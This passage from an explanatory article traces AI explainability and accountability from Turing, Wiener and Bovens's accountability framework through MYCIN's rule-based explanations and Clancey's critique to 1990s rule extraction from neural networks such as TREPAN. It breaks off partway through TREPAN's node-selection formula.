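# Explainability and Accountability in AI, from Expert Systems to Deep Learning

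## What explaining a decision and answering for it mean

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can get an account of how or why a system reached its output. Accountability is a relation in which one person or organisation must explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Both matter when an organisation uses a computer to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first or whom a court releases before trial. Someone who loses out may want to know how the system reached the decision, and may also want someone to answer for it. An explanation can help that person hold the organisation to account, but an organisation can explain a decision fully without being accountable to anyone.

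### Symbolic and sub-symbolic systems

Researchers have built AI systems in two broad ways. In one, symbolic AI, people write rules and facts in a form they can read, and the program reasons with them. A medical program might contain the rule that if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, the doctor should consider meningitis. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, used rules like this.

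A sub-symbolic system relies on learned numbers that have no individual meaning to a reader. The best-known kind is the neural network, which consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. To train the network, engineers repeatedly run it on examples with known answers, measure the errors, and let an algorithm adjust every weight slightly to reduce the errors. What the network learns about fevers is spread across thousands or billions of weights, and no single weight stands for "fever".

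Symbolic systems are not always easy to understand. A program with ten thousand interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, while a learned formula with three numbers may be simple.

### A loan application

An invented example makes the later distinctions easier to see. A bank scores each applicant for a loan with one formula, with all money in thousands:

Score = 30 + income − 0.5 × debt − 20 if the applicant has both a missed payment and no history with the bank

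The bank approves every applicant who scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20, a missed payment and no history with the bank. Her score is 30 + 40 − 10 − 20 = 40, so the bank refuses her.

The 20-point penalty applies only to new customers who have missed a payment. Without it, the applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan.

Anyone can check this sum by hand. The formula is a readable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A real lender's system may have hundreds of inputs and may have learned its numbers from past loans. With the toy version, a reader can compare any proposed explanation of the refusal with what the formula computed, which is seldom possible with a large neural network.

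### Why people cannot follow a system

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. The bank's formula, for example, is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it but not to the analyst who wrote it. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical training and complexity.

Secrecy is deliberate. A company may hide its method from competitors or from customers who could game it, and a state may do so for security. If the bank keeps its formula secret, disclosing it would resolve the applicant's difficulty.

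Lack of training would still be an obstacle after disclosure. Reading code is a specialist skill, so an applicant who receives the bank's software instead of the one-line formula may be no better off. She could learn to program or, more realistically, find an expert to read the code for her.

Even an expert with all the code, all the weights and plenty of time can be unable to explain in words how a complex model reached its answer. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over very many quantities at once and the scale and style of human reasoning. Her example was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would describe an 8 as two loops, one on top of the other. The network does not divide the task into loops and strokes, and the patterns in its weights match no step a person would take.

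The right remedy depends on which of these sources is present. A law that forces a company to publish its model addresses secrecy but does little about complexity. A company with a simple formula may also claim that it is too complex to explain when the company's real objection is to disclosure. In practice the sources often occur together, as when a secret, complicated model produces outputs for people with no training in statistics.

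### The early warnings

Opacity from complexity is as old as the idea of a learning machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested that, instead of trying to program an adult mind directly, engineers should program something like a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He remarked that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing listed the teacher's ignorance as an important feature of learning machines, not as a warning, and used it to argue against the common view that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

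Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change through learning if fixed rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", while the rules that govern the learning stay fixed. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The distinction matters for explanation because a bank could publish the entire procedure by which a neural network learned from its past loans, and an applicant would still not know what rule the network had learned.

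Ten years later Norbert Wiener treated the same ignorance as a reason for alarm. Wiener was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that the problem is mainly one of time. Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and criticism that comes afterwards is too late to prevent the harm, just as a driver who notices the danger only after the car has hit a wall has no effective control over the car.

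Wiener's main evidence came from checkers programs developed by IBM. A simple program gives a numerical weight to each of several factors, such as pieces gained and how freely the pieces can move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews its earlier games to work out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer. He concluded that the technique deprives the designer and operator of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

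Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off does not remove the difficulty, because people need information to know when to do it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt over unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener had little evidence for such broad conclusions. The same checkers programs were clumsy in the end game, by his own account, and he reasoned from board games to business and war by analogy.

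Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the shortened text reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote, "A machine is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, barring a malfunction, it produces only what someone put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer laid down. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears "largely unjustified" and wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

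Samuel's reply works against the claim that machines have wills of their own, but Wiener's argument did not depend on that claim. A programmer can write every instruction and still not know what the instructions will lead to, as when a program outplays its own programmer. Samuel had the stronger argument about who should answer for a machine. If the machine has no intentions, the people who build and use it cannot shift the blame onto it. Whether they can fairly be blamed for behaviour they could not foresee is a harder problem, which later writers named the responsibility gap.

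### Accountability

Many people use "accountability" for almost any good quality in an organisation, from openness to efficiency. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wrote that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower definition that lets an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case. An actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever may demand the account, which could be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a superior or, with automated decisions, the person affected.

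The actor first gives an account of what it did, including its procedures, its results and, when something has gone wrong, its reasons. The forum then questions the account, and can ask both whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and a negative judgement often brings a penalty.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of a penalty, since an actor who reports and defends its conduct has arguably already been held to account. Bovens included it because without it the actor merely supplies information and commits itself to nothing. He required only that consequences be possible, and he preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress.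 The consequences can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. If the bank posted its formula on its website, it would be transparent, which would help a forum that needs facts, but publication does not ensure that any particular body examines the formula. Consulting customers before the bank adopts the formula is not accountability either, because accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place. Control is also broader than accountability, since an order or a financial incentive can steer an organisation without obliging it to explain itself.

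Accountability looks backward, which matters given Wiener's worry about speed. The refused applicant can complain a week later and may still get her loan. When a system acts within seconds and the harm is permanent, a forum can establish what happened and perhaps compensate the victims, but it cannot undo the act. However, Bovens pointed out that accountability also works in advance, because actors who expect a hostile judgement adjust their conduct.

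Large organisations often face what Bovens called the problem of many eyes. They answer to several forums, and one document is unlikely to satisfy them all because each forum wants different information and applies different standards. A court would ask whether the bank's penalty for newcomers is lawful. An auditor might ask whether staff followed the approved procedure, and a professional body might ask whether the analysts did competent work.

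The problem of many hands is the same difficulty from the forum's side. One employee proposed the penalty of 20, a committee approved it, a software firm built it into the software and a clerk typed the applicant's details. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, without tracing individual contributions. It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thought fair only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by what he or she did. Bovens considered this last option the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to know in detail who did what.

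Responsibility differs from accountability. A person is responsible for an outcome when it falls within her duties or when others can properly credit or blame her for it, even if nobody ever asks her about it. The analyst who set the penalty carelessly is responsible for its effects. She becomes accountable when she has to explain her choice to someone who can act on the answer. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, noted that Dutch has *verantwoordelijkheid* for something like responsibility and *verantwoording* for something like accountability, and that both derive from the verb for answering.

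Legal liability is narrower than accountability. A party is liable when the law attaches a remedy or penalty to it, such as damages or a fine. Courts are one kind of forum, and Bovens regarded legal accountability as the least ambiguous type because detailed legal standards guide the scrutiny. But liability and account-giving can each occur without the other. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not anyone was at fault, and it may never explain how the harm came about. Conversely, a manager may have to defend a decision before her board, and lose her post over it, even though she has broken no law.

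### Explanation and justification

Under Bovens's definition, the actor is obliged "to explain and to justify", which are two different tasks. An explanation is an account of how or why a system reached an output. A justification gives reasons why the decision was right by some standard outside the system, such as medicine or law.

The arithmetic that produced a score of 40 explains the refusal completely, but it gives no reason to think that the bank should have refused. To judge that, one would have to know whether newcomers with a missed payment default more often, and by enough to justify a penalty of 20; whether the law permits the bank to treat them worse than existing customers; and whether the applicant did miss a payment. If another customer's missed payment was recorded in her file by mistake, the sum and the explanation are still correct, but the refusal is wrong.

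A decision can also be justified without being explained. Suppose that a bank officer, asked to defend the refusal, writes that a debt equal to half the applicant's income is a heavy burden for a new borrower. That might be a respectable reason to refuse a loan, but it is not why the bank refused this one. The formula subtracts half of any debt, regardless of the income or the borrower, and a new borrower with the same income and debt but a clean record would have scored 60 and got the loan. People also give such after-the-fact reasons for their own decisions. A forum therefore risks judging an argument that had no part in the decision, while the bank continues to refuse other applicants under the actual rule.

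### Four questions for any explanation

Four questions follow from these distinctions, and one can put them to a printout from a rule-based program as well as to a paragraph from a language model:

- Does it report what the system did?
- Does it show whether the decision was warranted?
- Can the recipient use it?
- Does anyone have to answer and put things right?

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system computed. A letter telling the applicant that the bank refused her "because of a missed payment" is misleading, since a missed payment alone has no effect under the formula. A letter that mentions the missed payment together with her lack of history is more faithful, and one that gives the full sum is entirely faithful.

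Whether the decision was justified depends on evidence that the formula does not contain, such as repayment records, the law and the accuracy of the applicant's file. A faithful explanation can show which facts and rules need checking, but not what the check will find.

How useful an explanation is depends on what the recipient is trying to do. An applicant who accepts the bank's refusal and wants a loan next year needs recourse, meaning steps she can take to get a better decision later. An applicant who believes the bank has made a mistake needs contestability, meaning a way to show that the decision was wrong and have the bank reverse it. Advice to earn more would help the first applicant but not someone whose file is wrong. An engineer at the bank looking for a fault in the software would need a different explanation.

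No wording of the explanation can make somebody answer for the decision. The bank might send a letter that is faithful, well argued and full of practical detail, but from an address that accepts no replies. The applicant could then have proof that she had never missed a payment, and nobody at the bank would have to look at it.

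## How expert systems explained their conclusions

An expert system is a symbolic AI program that gives specialist advice using knowledge from human experts. A group at Stanford University built the best-known early example, MYCIN, to help doctors choose antibiotics for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. A doctor could ask MYCIN why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would print the rules involved. These explanations accurately reported what the program had done, but they were much less help to a doctor who wanted to know whether the rules were right.

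### Rules and goals

MYCIN's Rule 9 uses a bacterium's shape and its reaction to the Gram stain, a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. If the organism is Gram-negative and round, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the expert would believe the conclusion if the findings were definite, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When the findings were uncertain, MYCIN scaled the number down. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, the second rule closed a fraction b of the gap between a and 1. The combined certainty was a + b × (1 − a), so 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

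MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected every rule whose conclusion concerned an organism's identity and tried them one by one. If a rule depended on something still unknown, such as the organism's shape, finding that out became a new goal. The program then tried the rules relevant to the new goal or asked the doctor. Each question could therefore be traced to a rule that required the answer.

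As it ran, the program stored a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry held a goal and the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. The program also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule created a new goal, the program attached that goal beneath the entry containing the rule.

### Asking WHY and HOW

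In one exchange that Scott and colleagues reproduce, a doctor has answered 14 questions, and MYCIN's next question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rest of Rule 37: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.

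When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one goal and shows that Rule 3 uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

The command HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its support. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to an organism that grows only without oxygen. When the doctor asks the same about the Gram stain, the program replies, "You said so [question 11]".

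The program answered both commands by looking up steps in its reasoning tree, without having to compose an argument. For WHY, it found the rule that had created the current goal, and then the higher goal that rule served. For HOW, it looked further down the tree for the rule or question that had supplied the fact. It could also translate rules into English almost automatically, because the programmers had built them all from a library of 60 standard components and written an English template for each. A newly added rule therefore needed no extra text.

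Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English after the consultation. The program sorted these into types by matching them against about 50 patterns, using a dictionary of some 1,400 words. When a doctor asked how it had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, it printed the history of that conclusion. The doctor had suggested *E. coli* earlier with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules had raised the figure to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. If a doctor asked why the program had not reached some conclusion, it found the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had prevented them from applying.

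The system's explanations came straight from the record of its run, so they accurately described the computation. They also made factual errors easy to find. A doctor who had entered the wrong stain result could trace the mistake to question 11 and see which rules had relied on it.

### Why the builders wanted explanations

The explanation facility began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's history, recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that an English version would give doctors a partial justification for each question the system asked. Randall Davis later turned this command into WHY and added HOW.

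A 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry strengthened the team's interest. Gorry belonged to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose program used decision analysis to advise on acute kidney failure, comparing possible actions by the probability and value of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought this was not enough. He argued that experts could use and improve a program directly only if it identified its facts and steps in terms a physician could understand, so that the physician could correct them.

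MYCIN's builders also expected doctors to reject advice they could not question. Shortliffe and Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, tested this belief with a questionnaire in 1980. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) reports the answers of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The researchers also chose 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors at random within each specialty, and 61 of them responded. Physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

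| What the system should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
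| Leave the need for specialists unchanged | 0.46 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to voice commands | 0.26 |
| Leave the need for paraprofessionals unchanged | 0.26 |
| Greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

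Physicians rated explanation as their most important demand. The ratings did not differ between groups of physicians the way their expectations about computers did. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. Their demands had risen overall, from a mean of 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance stayed the same.

The questionnaire behind the table did not test whether doctors cared more about explanation than about accuracy. Its two statements about accuracy both concerned whether a system should *never* make a mistake, and a doctor could reject that standard as unrealistic while still caring a great deal about error rates. It had no statement about whether a system should be as accurate as a specialist.

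The sample also leaned towards doctors close to Stanford, many of whom had signed up to hear about medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, but saw "no reason to assume" that a national survey would produce very different results. The physicians were also giving opinions about hypothetical systems. The survey supports the builders' belief that doctors would ask for explanations, but it cannot show whether explanations would improve their decisions.

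### What the rules left out

MYCIN's success as an adviser suggested that its rules might also be good teaching material. William Clancey, a doctoral student on the project, used them to build GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. He wrote in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student.

Clancey's best-known example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could apply and cite this rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it. Tetracycline deposits in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled puzzling over the rule soon after he joined the project, because he understood every word but could not see why it was correct.

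Leaving out the reason for the rule affects treatment as well as teaching. A doctor who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can see that breaking it is justified when the infection might kill the child. Someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether it is an absolute prohibition or a sensible default.

Clancey used the term "support" for this kind of missing knowledge, the medical or social facts that make a rule correct. It was missing partly because experts had trouble stating it. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The steps between a finding and a conclusion usually stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them each time.

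Justifications also have no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could stop at discoloured teeth, go on to the drug's deposition in bone, or continue to the chemistry of the bonds involved. A justification can also help people remember a rule even if it is false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited the account, but it still worked as a memory aid.

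MYCIN's rules also left out strategy, the plan behind the order of the questions. In one consultation the program asked about neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcoholism. There was no line of thought for a student to find in that sequence, because the program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. In other cases the order was deliberate. A rule's author might put "the infection is meningitis" ahead of "the infection is bacterial" so that the program would settle the broader question first. Nothing in the record showed whether an order was deliberate.

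The third omission was structure, Clancey's term for the relations that organise medical concepts, such as which diseases are types of which others. The knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule linked alcoholism to particular causes of meningitis, but only for patients over 17. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age limit so that the program would not ask about a child's drinking. The printout reproduced the rule accurately but did not give this reason, so a reader would naturally mistake the limit for a medical fact about meningitis.

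According to Clancey, the certainty factors in rules about causes generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw 0.4 beside a dangerous organism could not tell how much of the figure reflected the organism's likelihood and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

### Attempts to supply the missing knowledge

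Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical knowledge. Its strategic rules mentioned no particular disease. One rule was to investigate a disease's unusual causes, if it had any, and a separate map of diseases labeled which causes were unusual. For bacterial meningitis, the program used this label to retrieve three groups of organisms and investigated each in turn. It could therefore explain why it asked a question by citing a general plan that a student could apply to other diseases.

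The separation was incomplete. The order of NEOMYCIN's strategic rules still hid a preference for looking at alternatives on the same level of the disease map before going deeper. NEOMYCIN also still lacked the support knowledge. To show what that knowledge might look like, Clancey described a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that an alcoholic patient may breathe secretions from the throat into the lungs, which lets organisms in, and that the patient is less able to resist infection. The reader had to fill in the remaining steps by knowing how the body works.

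In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), William Swartout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that a trace can show a user what a program did but not why that was reasonable. Programmers need that knowledge only while writing the code, he observed, and usually do not include it in the program.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, used one program, an automatic programmer, to write another that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. People gave XPLAIN a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles for treatment. The automatic programmer began with an abstract goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and used the principles to divide it into smaller and smaller steps until it reached working code, and XPLAIN stored every division.

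Suppose a doctor asks why the adviser lowers the dose when a patient's blood calcium is high. In the medical model, high calcium makes the heart more likely to produce beats of its own, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, and digitalis has the same effect. Under one of the principles, if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effect worse, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose. The adviser's code contains only the check and the reduction. XPLAIN can go back through the stored divisions to recover the principle and the facts that explain both steps.

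This is much closer to a justification than anything MYCIN could print, although the user still has to trust the medical model and the principles. The method could not explain a program that people had already written by hand, because the record exists only if the automatic programmer writes the adviser from the start. Swartout and others continued the work in a project called Explainable Expert Systems, where the emphasis moved towards conversation. Clancey later contrasted his own early picture of the program as an all-knowing expert with work by Johanna Moore and Swartout that treated an explanation as something the system and the user work out together.

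Different users also need different amounts of detail. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that chose which steps to show based on the user's knowledge. The builder scored each medical concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentioned concepts whose complexity was between the user's rating and two points above it, and it always mentioned the first and last links in the chain of reasoning. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise.

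One of their examples explains how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. For a user with expertise 3, the program gave one intermediate step, a rise of calcium in the blood. For a user with expertise 6, it added the breakdown of bone, the cells that carry it out and the rise of calcium in the urine. High blood calcium had a complexity of only 3, so the complexity test alone would have excluded it from the second answer, but the program kept it because its importance was 8.

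Wallis and Shortliffe also separated rules that run from cause to effect from rules that run from effect to cause. When the red blood cells of a fetus break down, a pigment called bilirubin almost always builds up in the surrounding fluid. High bilirubin is weaker evidence of such a breakdown, because the mother's blood in the fluid can raise it too. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect)

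P(effect) is the sum of the contributions of all possible causes. Doctors seldom have all these figures, so the researchers preferred to ask an expert for the certainty directly. The program's explanation described the causal process and named the other possible causes, so that a user could see why the evidence did not prove the conclusion.

The prototype had no English interface, and its scores were the builder's own estimates. Commercial systems mostly used simpler methods. Tong reported in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990) that almost all commercial expert system shells, the packages to which a buyer adds rules, had adopted explanation by trace, as in MYCIN. To explain the rules themselves, most shells could only print text written in advance for each rule. If a company later changed a rule but forgot to change its text, the explanation would no longer match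 the program.

### Were rule-based systems transparent?

A single MYCIN rule was usually transparent, since a doctor could read it and see what it required. The whole collection of rules was much less transparent, though people often describe symbolic systems that way when they contrast them with neural networks.

*The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reported that MYCIN's rules were difficult to modify for people who had not written them. Turning the rules into NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who had, because they had kept no record of what each condition was for. One rule divided the protein level in spinal fluid into five ranges and attached several certainty factors to each. An expert could summarize the rule by saying that low protein suggests a virus, and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A newcomer who saw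 only the numbers would have had trouble working out that principle, or knowing which numbers to change if medical knowledge changed.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had applied Wiener's warning about machines that exceed their makers' understanding to ordinary programs that people had written line by line. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that teams of programmers build large systems over many years, and that by the time an organisation depends on one, most of the original programmers have left and no single person understands the whole. Staff become afraid to alter the system because a change in one place may have unpredictable effects elsewhere, so the criteria inside it become very hard to revise. Weizenbaum also saw this as a problem of responsibility, because people cannot defend criteria they do not know.

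Weizenbaum was writing about large software in general and relied on argument and example more than on measurement. Later experience with a large expert system supports part of his case. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a rule-based program called XCON, originally R1, to check customers' orders and work out which components each computer needed. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Each rule acted on a shared store of facts, so adding one could affect when many others applied.

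The company responded much as Clancey had. Its engineers began to rewrite XCON in a new language, RIME, that made the purpose and order of groups of rules more explicit. XCON was opaque because of its size, and engineers could reduce the problem by reorganising it, partly because each rule was about recognisable things such as cables and cabinets, and someone had written it for a reason. Neural networks offer engineers neither advantage. Researchers later extracted rules from trained networks, but the results were at best like MYCIN's printout, with no expert to ask about the reasons behind them.

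By 1993 Clancey had concluded that being a "glass box" is a relation between a system's design and the practices of the community that uses it, rather than a property of the system alone. MYCIN's rules were fairly clear to the doctors who had written them, who could supply the missing medical knowledge from memory, but obscure to a medical student or to the computer scientist puzzling over tetracycline.

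### Who answered for the advice

MYCIN gave advice, and a doctor decided whether to follow it. Its builders saw this as a reason for the system to explain its advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* observes that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, so they need to understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate and must sometimes be persuaded that it is.

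In Bovens's terms, the arrangement left a human actor whom a hospital, medical board or court could question. It also meant that the program's designers did not have to decide how a machine could be held accountable. But it assumed that the doctor could judge the advice, and MYCIN's explanations only partly helped her do so. She could check every fact and see every rule, but not the medical reasons behind the rules. If a medical board asked why she had withheld tetracycline from a child, citing the rule's number would be no defence, and she would have to explain the risk to the child's teeth herself. The same problem arises under current laws that require organisations to give reasons for automated decisions, whenever a system can cite its rule but not the grounds for it.

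The doctors who most needed advice about infections were also likely to be the least able to spot a bad rule. A specialist might notice that a certainty factor was too high, but a general practitioner would probably accept it. If the patient then came to harm, the doctor would be the first to face questions for a mistake made by the expert who chose the number or the team that failed to test it. Holding those people to account would require a forum with authority over them and a record of who wrote each rule and on what evidence, but the history tree recorded only the consultation.

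Physicians seem to have been uneasy about their own position. Those in Teach and Shortliffe's survey leaned slightly towards expecting patients to blame the computer for errors in their care, and they firmly rejected the idea that such a system should become the standard for acceptable practice. If it had, a doctor who overruled the program could have faced a board that treated its advice as the correct answer, leaving her responsible for a decision she was not free to make.

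MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so no court or medical board had to decide how to divide responsibility between the doctor and the people who wrote the rules. Its explanations were meant for the doctor using it. A patient who wanted to know why she was given one drug rather than another would have had to ask the doctor, and how much she learned would have depended on what the doctor understood and chose to tell her.

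## Early neural networks: extracting rules or choosing a readable model

A trained neural network has only its weights, and nothing like the history tree that MYCIN consulted when a doctor typed WHY. In the 1990s some researchers tried to recover rules from networks after training. Others preferred a model that people could read from the start, even if it was slightly less accurate. The doctors and computer scientists on a pneumonia project chose a readable model, and researchers still disagree about how much accuracy is lost by doing so.

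### Why a network has no rules to print

An engineer can log every operation a network performs to produce an answer, but the log would contain only multiplications and sums, and no line would correspond to a statement about medicine or credit.

Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons why networks are hard to read. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. Many also had hidden units between the inputs and the output. These units combine several inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of others. In the bank's loan formula, each extra thousand of debt always lowers the score by half a point, but in a network, more debt might lower one applicant's score and raise another's.

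Networks often encode a recognisable idea, such as "overstretched borrower", as a pattern of activity across many hidden units rather than in a single unit, and each unit takes part in several patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

A very small network does have exact rules. Craven's example has five yes-or-no inputs, here called A to E, and no hidden units. If each letter counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the network answers yes whenever

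6A + 4B + 4C + 0D − 4E > 9

If A and B are true and E is false, the sum is at least 10, because C can only add to it and D has no effect. The rule "if A and B and not E, then yes" therefore always holds. Without "not E" the rule would fail, because the sum could drop to 6. The same reasoning gives two more rules, "if A and B and C, then yes" and "if A and C and not E, then yes". Together, the three rules mean that the network outputs yes when A is true and at least two of B, C and "not E" are true.

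This kind of search becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. Five inputs allow 243 rules, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Hidden layers, and inputs such as age that can take many values, make the search harder still.

### Getting rules out of a network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the methods available at the time. They thought that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. They distinguished methods mainly by how much of the network's internal structure each one uses. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then joins them together. A pedagogical method ignores the weights and learns rules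 from the network's outputs for different inputs. Some methods combine the two approaches.

The survey also compared methods by the form of their rules, their computing time and whether they needed a special kind of network. It judged the rules by their accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network, consistency (whether rules from a retrained network would classify cases the same way) and comprehensibility, measured by the number and length of the rules.

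Decompositional methods work best when the hidden units already have a meaning before extraction. Towell and Shavlik gave them one by building an expert's rough rules into a network. They then trained the network on examples and extracted the corrected rules. Many other methods treated each hidden unit as either on or off, and tended to produce too many rules for anyone to read.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents a way to prove that a proposed rule is right. The method gives each unit a range of possible values and narrows the ranges layer by layer. If the rule's conditions are incompatible with the opposite answer, the rule must hold. This can prove individual rules, but Thrun had no procedure for finding a short set of rules that described the whole network.

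### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a pedagogical method that describes a trained network with a decision tree, a flowchart in which each answer leads to another question or to a final classification. The description is approximate so that it can be short.

An ordinary tree-learning program picks the question that best separates the training examples into their classes, then repeats the process within each branch. Each branch receives fewer examples than the one above it, so the program often chooses the lowest questions from very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new cases and using the network to classify them.

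The algorithm first replaces the true answers in the training data with the network's answers, because the tree has to imitate the network, including its mistakes. Before choosing each question, it checks that it has at least 1,000 cases that would reach that point in the tree. If there are too few, it generates the rest by drawing a random value for each input, based on how often each value occurs in the training data. The questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which suits networks because they also add up evidence.

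The program next has to decide which branch to extend. For each branch end, or node, n, it calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

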